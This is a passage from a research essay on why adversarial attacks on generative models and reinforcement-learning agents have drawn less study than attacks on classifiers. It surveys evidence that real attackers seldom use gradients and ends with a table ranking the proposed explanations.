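Ruiz and colleagues wrote of "disrupting" deepfakes, Li and colleagues of "cloaks", and the Glaze and PhotoGuard teams of protection, but all of these are technically attacks on a GAN or a VAE. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) describes the wider trend of using attacks for purposes that benefit people. Ramanaik and colleagues also point to research on instability in inverse problems, where a network reconstructs a picture from indirect measurements and a small measurement error can spoil the result.

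Reinforcement learning is closely related to robust control. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots together with an adversary that disturbed them, with the aim of producing better controllers. On four robots, the resulting policies earned more reward on average than those trained by an ordinary method, even without a disturbance. Gu and colleagues treat malicious attacks as one kind of disturbance, alongside random noise and changes in the robot or its surroundings.

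This explanation is the best established, because anyone can check that these papers exist and contain attacks. How much of the gap it explains is unknown. A proper count would also have to search for hidden attacks on classifiers, for example in work on spam and malware, and the gap might then shrink only a little.

### Did attention move elsewhere?

The move towards language models that Rando and colleagues describe came too late to explain the gap in the surveys of 2019 and 2021. It may help explain why the gap has lasted, especially for GANs, which are no longer usually used to generate pictures. The effect on VAEs is mixed because Stable Diffusion and similar generators contain a VAE encoder, so some of the attention given to diffusion models also went to VAEs.

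### Why attackers outside research seldom compute gradients

There is little sign of real attacks that might guide research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the system flagged about 9,000 phishing pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

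This evidence is incomplete, because a page that fooled the system completely would not have been among the uncertain cases. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also notes that it can be hard to tell whether a model is under attack or is receiving new but genuine inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation, that attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner the last, so fewer queries did not mean less time. Of the research papers they examined, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.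 Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other checks and does not respond at once, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from each attempt.

Later work mostly agrees, though some of it relies on the same evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it bases this on earlier work rather than a new search. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who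 else would want to.

Many practitioners see little urgency in adversarial attacks. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, and cited a survey in which almost 90 per cent of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. *Ares* (2022) quotes a survey response that the subject "looks futuristic". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

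An attacker without gradients may still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Artists who run tools such as Glaze are one group outside research that does use gradients.

This does little to explain why researchers studied attacks on classifiers first. Real attackers seldom use gradients against classifiers either, yet researchers have written thousands of papers on such attacks.

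### Ranking the explanations

For each kind of model, the table ranks the explanations by strength of evidence, with 1 the strongest. "Conjecture" means there is no direct evidence that the factor reduced the number of attacks, even where the difficulty itself is well documented.

| Explanation | VAEs | GANs | Deep reinforcement learning | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks appear under other names | 1 | 1 | 2 | Established, size unknown |
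| Costly, variable experiments and no shared benchmark | Not proposed | Not proposed | 1 | Costs documented, effect conjecture |
| Attacks are hard to optimise | 2 | 5 | 3 | Difficulty documented, effect conjecture |
| Success is hard to define | 3 | 2 | 7 | Difficulty documented, effect conjecture |
| Attention moved to newer models | 4 | 3 | 4 | Shift reported, effect conjecture |
| No plausible victim | 5 | 4 | 6 | Conjecture |
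| Models were too new | 6 | 6 | 5 | Conjecture, and a poor fit by 2021 |

Neighbouring explanations in this ranking could easily swap places. For reinforcement learning, cost ranks first because specialists in the field name the lack of benchmarks as an obstacle and others have measured the expense. The explanation that attacks are studied under other names ranks second because much of robust control deals with accidents and changing conditions, so only part of it counts as research on attacks. The new benchmarks offer a partial test. If attacks on agents multiply now that researchers can share environments and code, while attacks on VAEs do not, the lack of benchmarks probably mattered.
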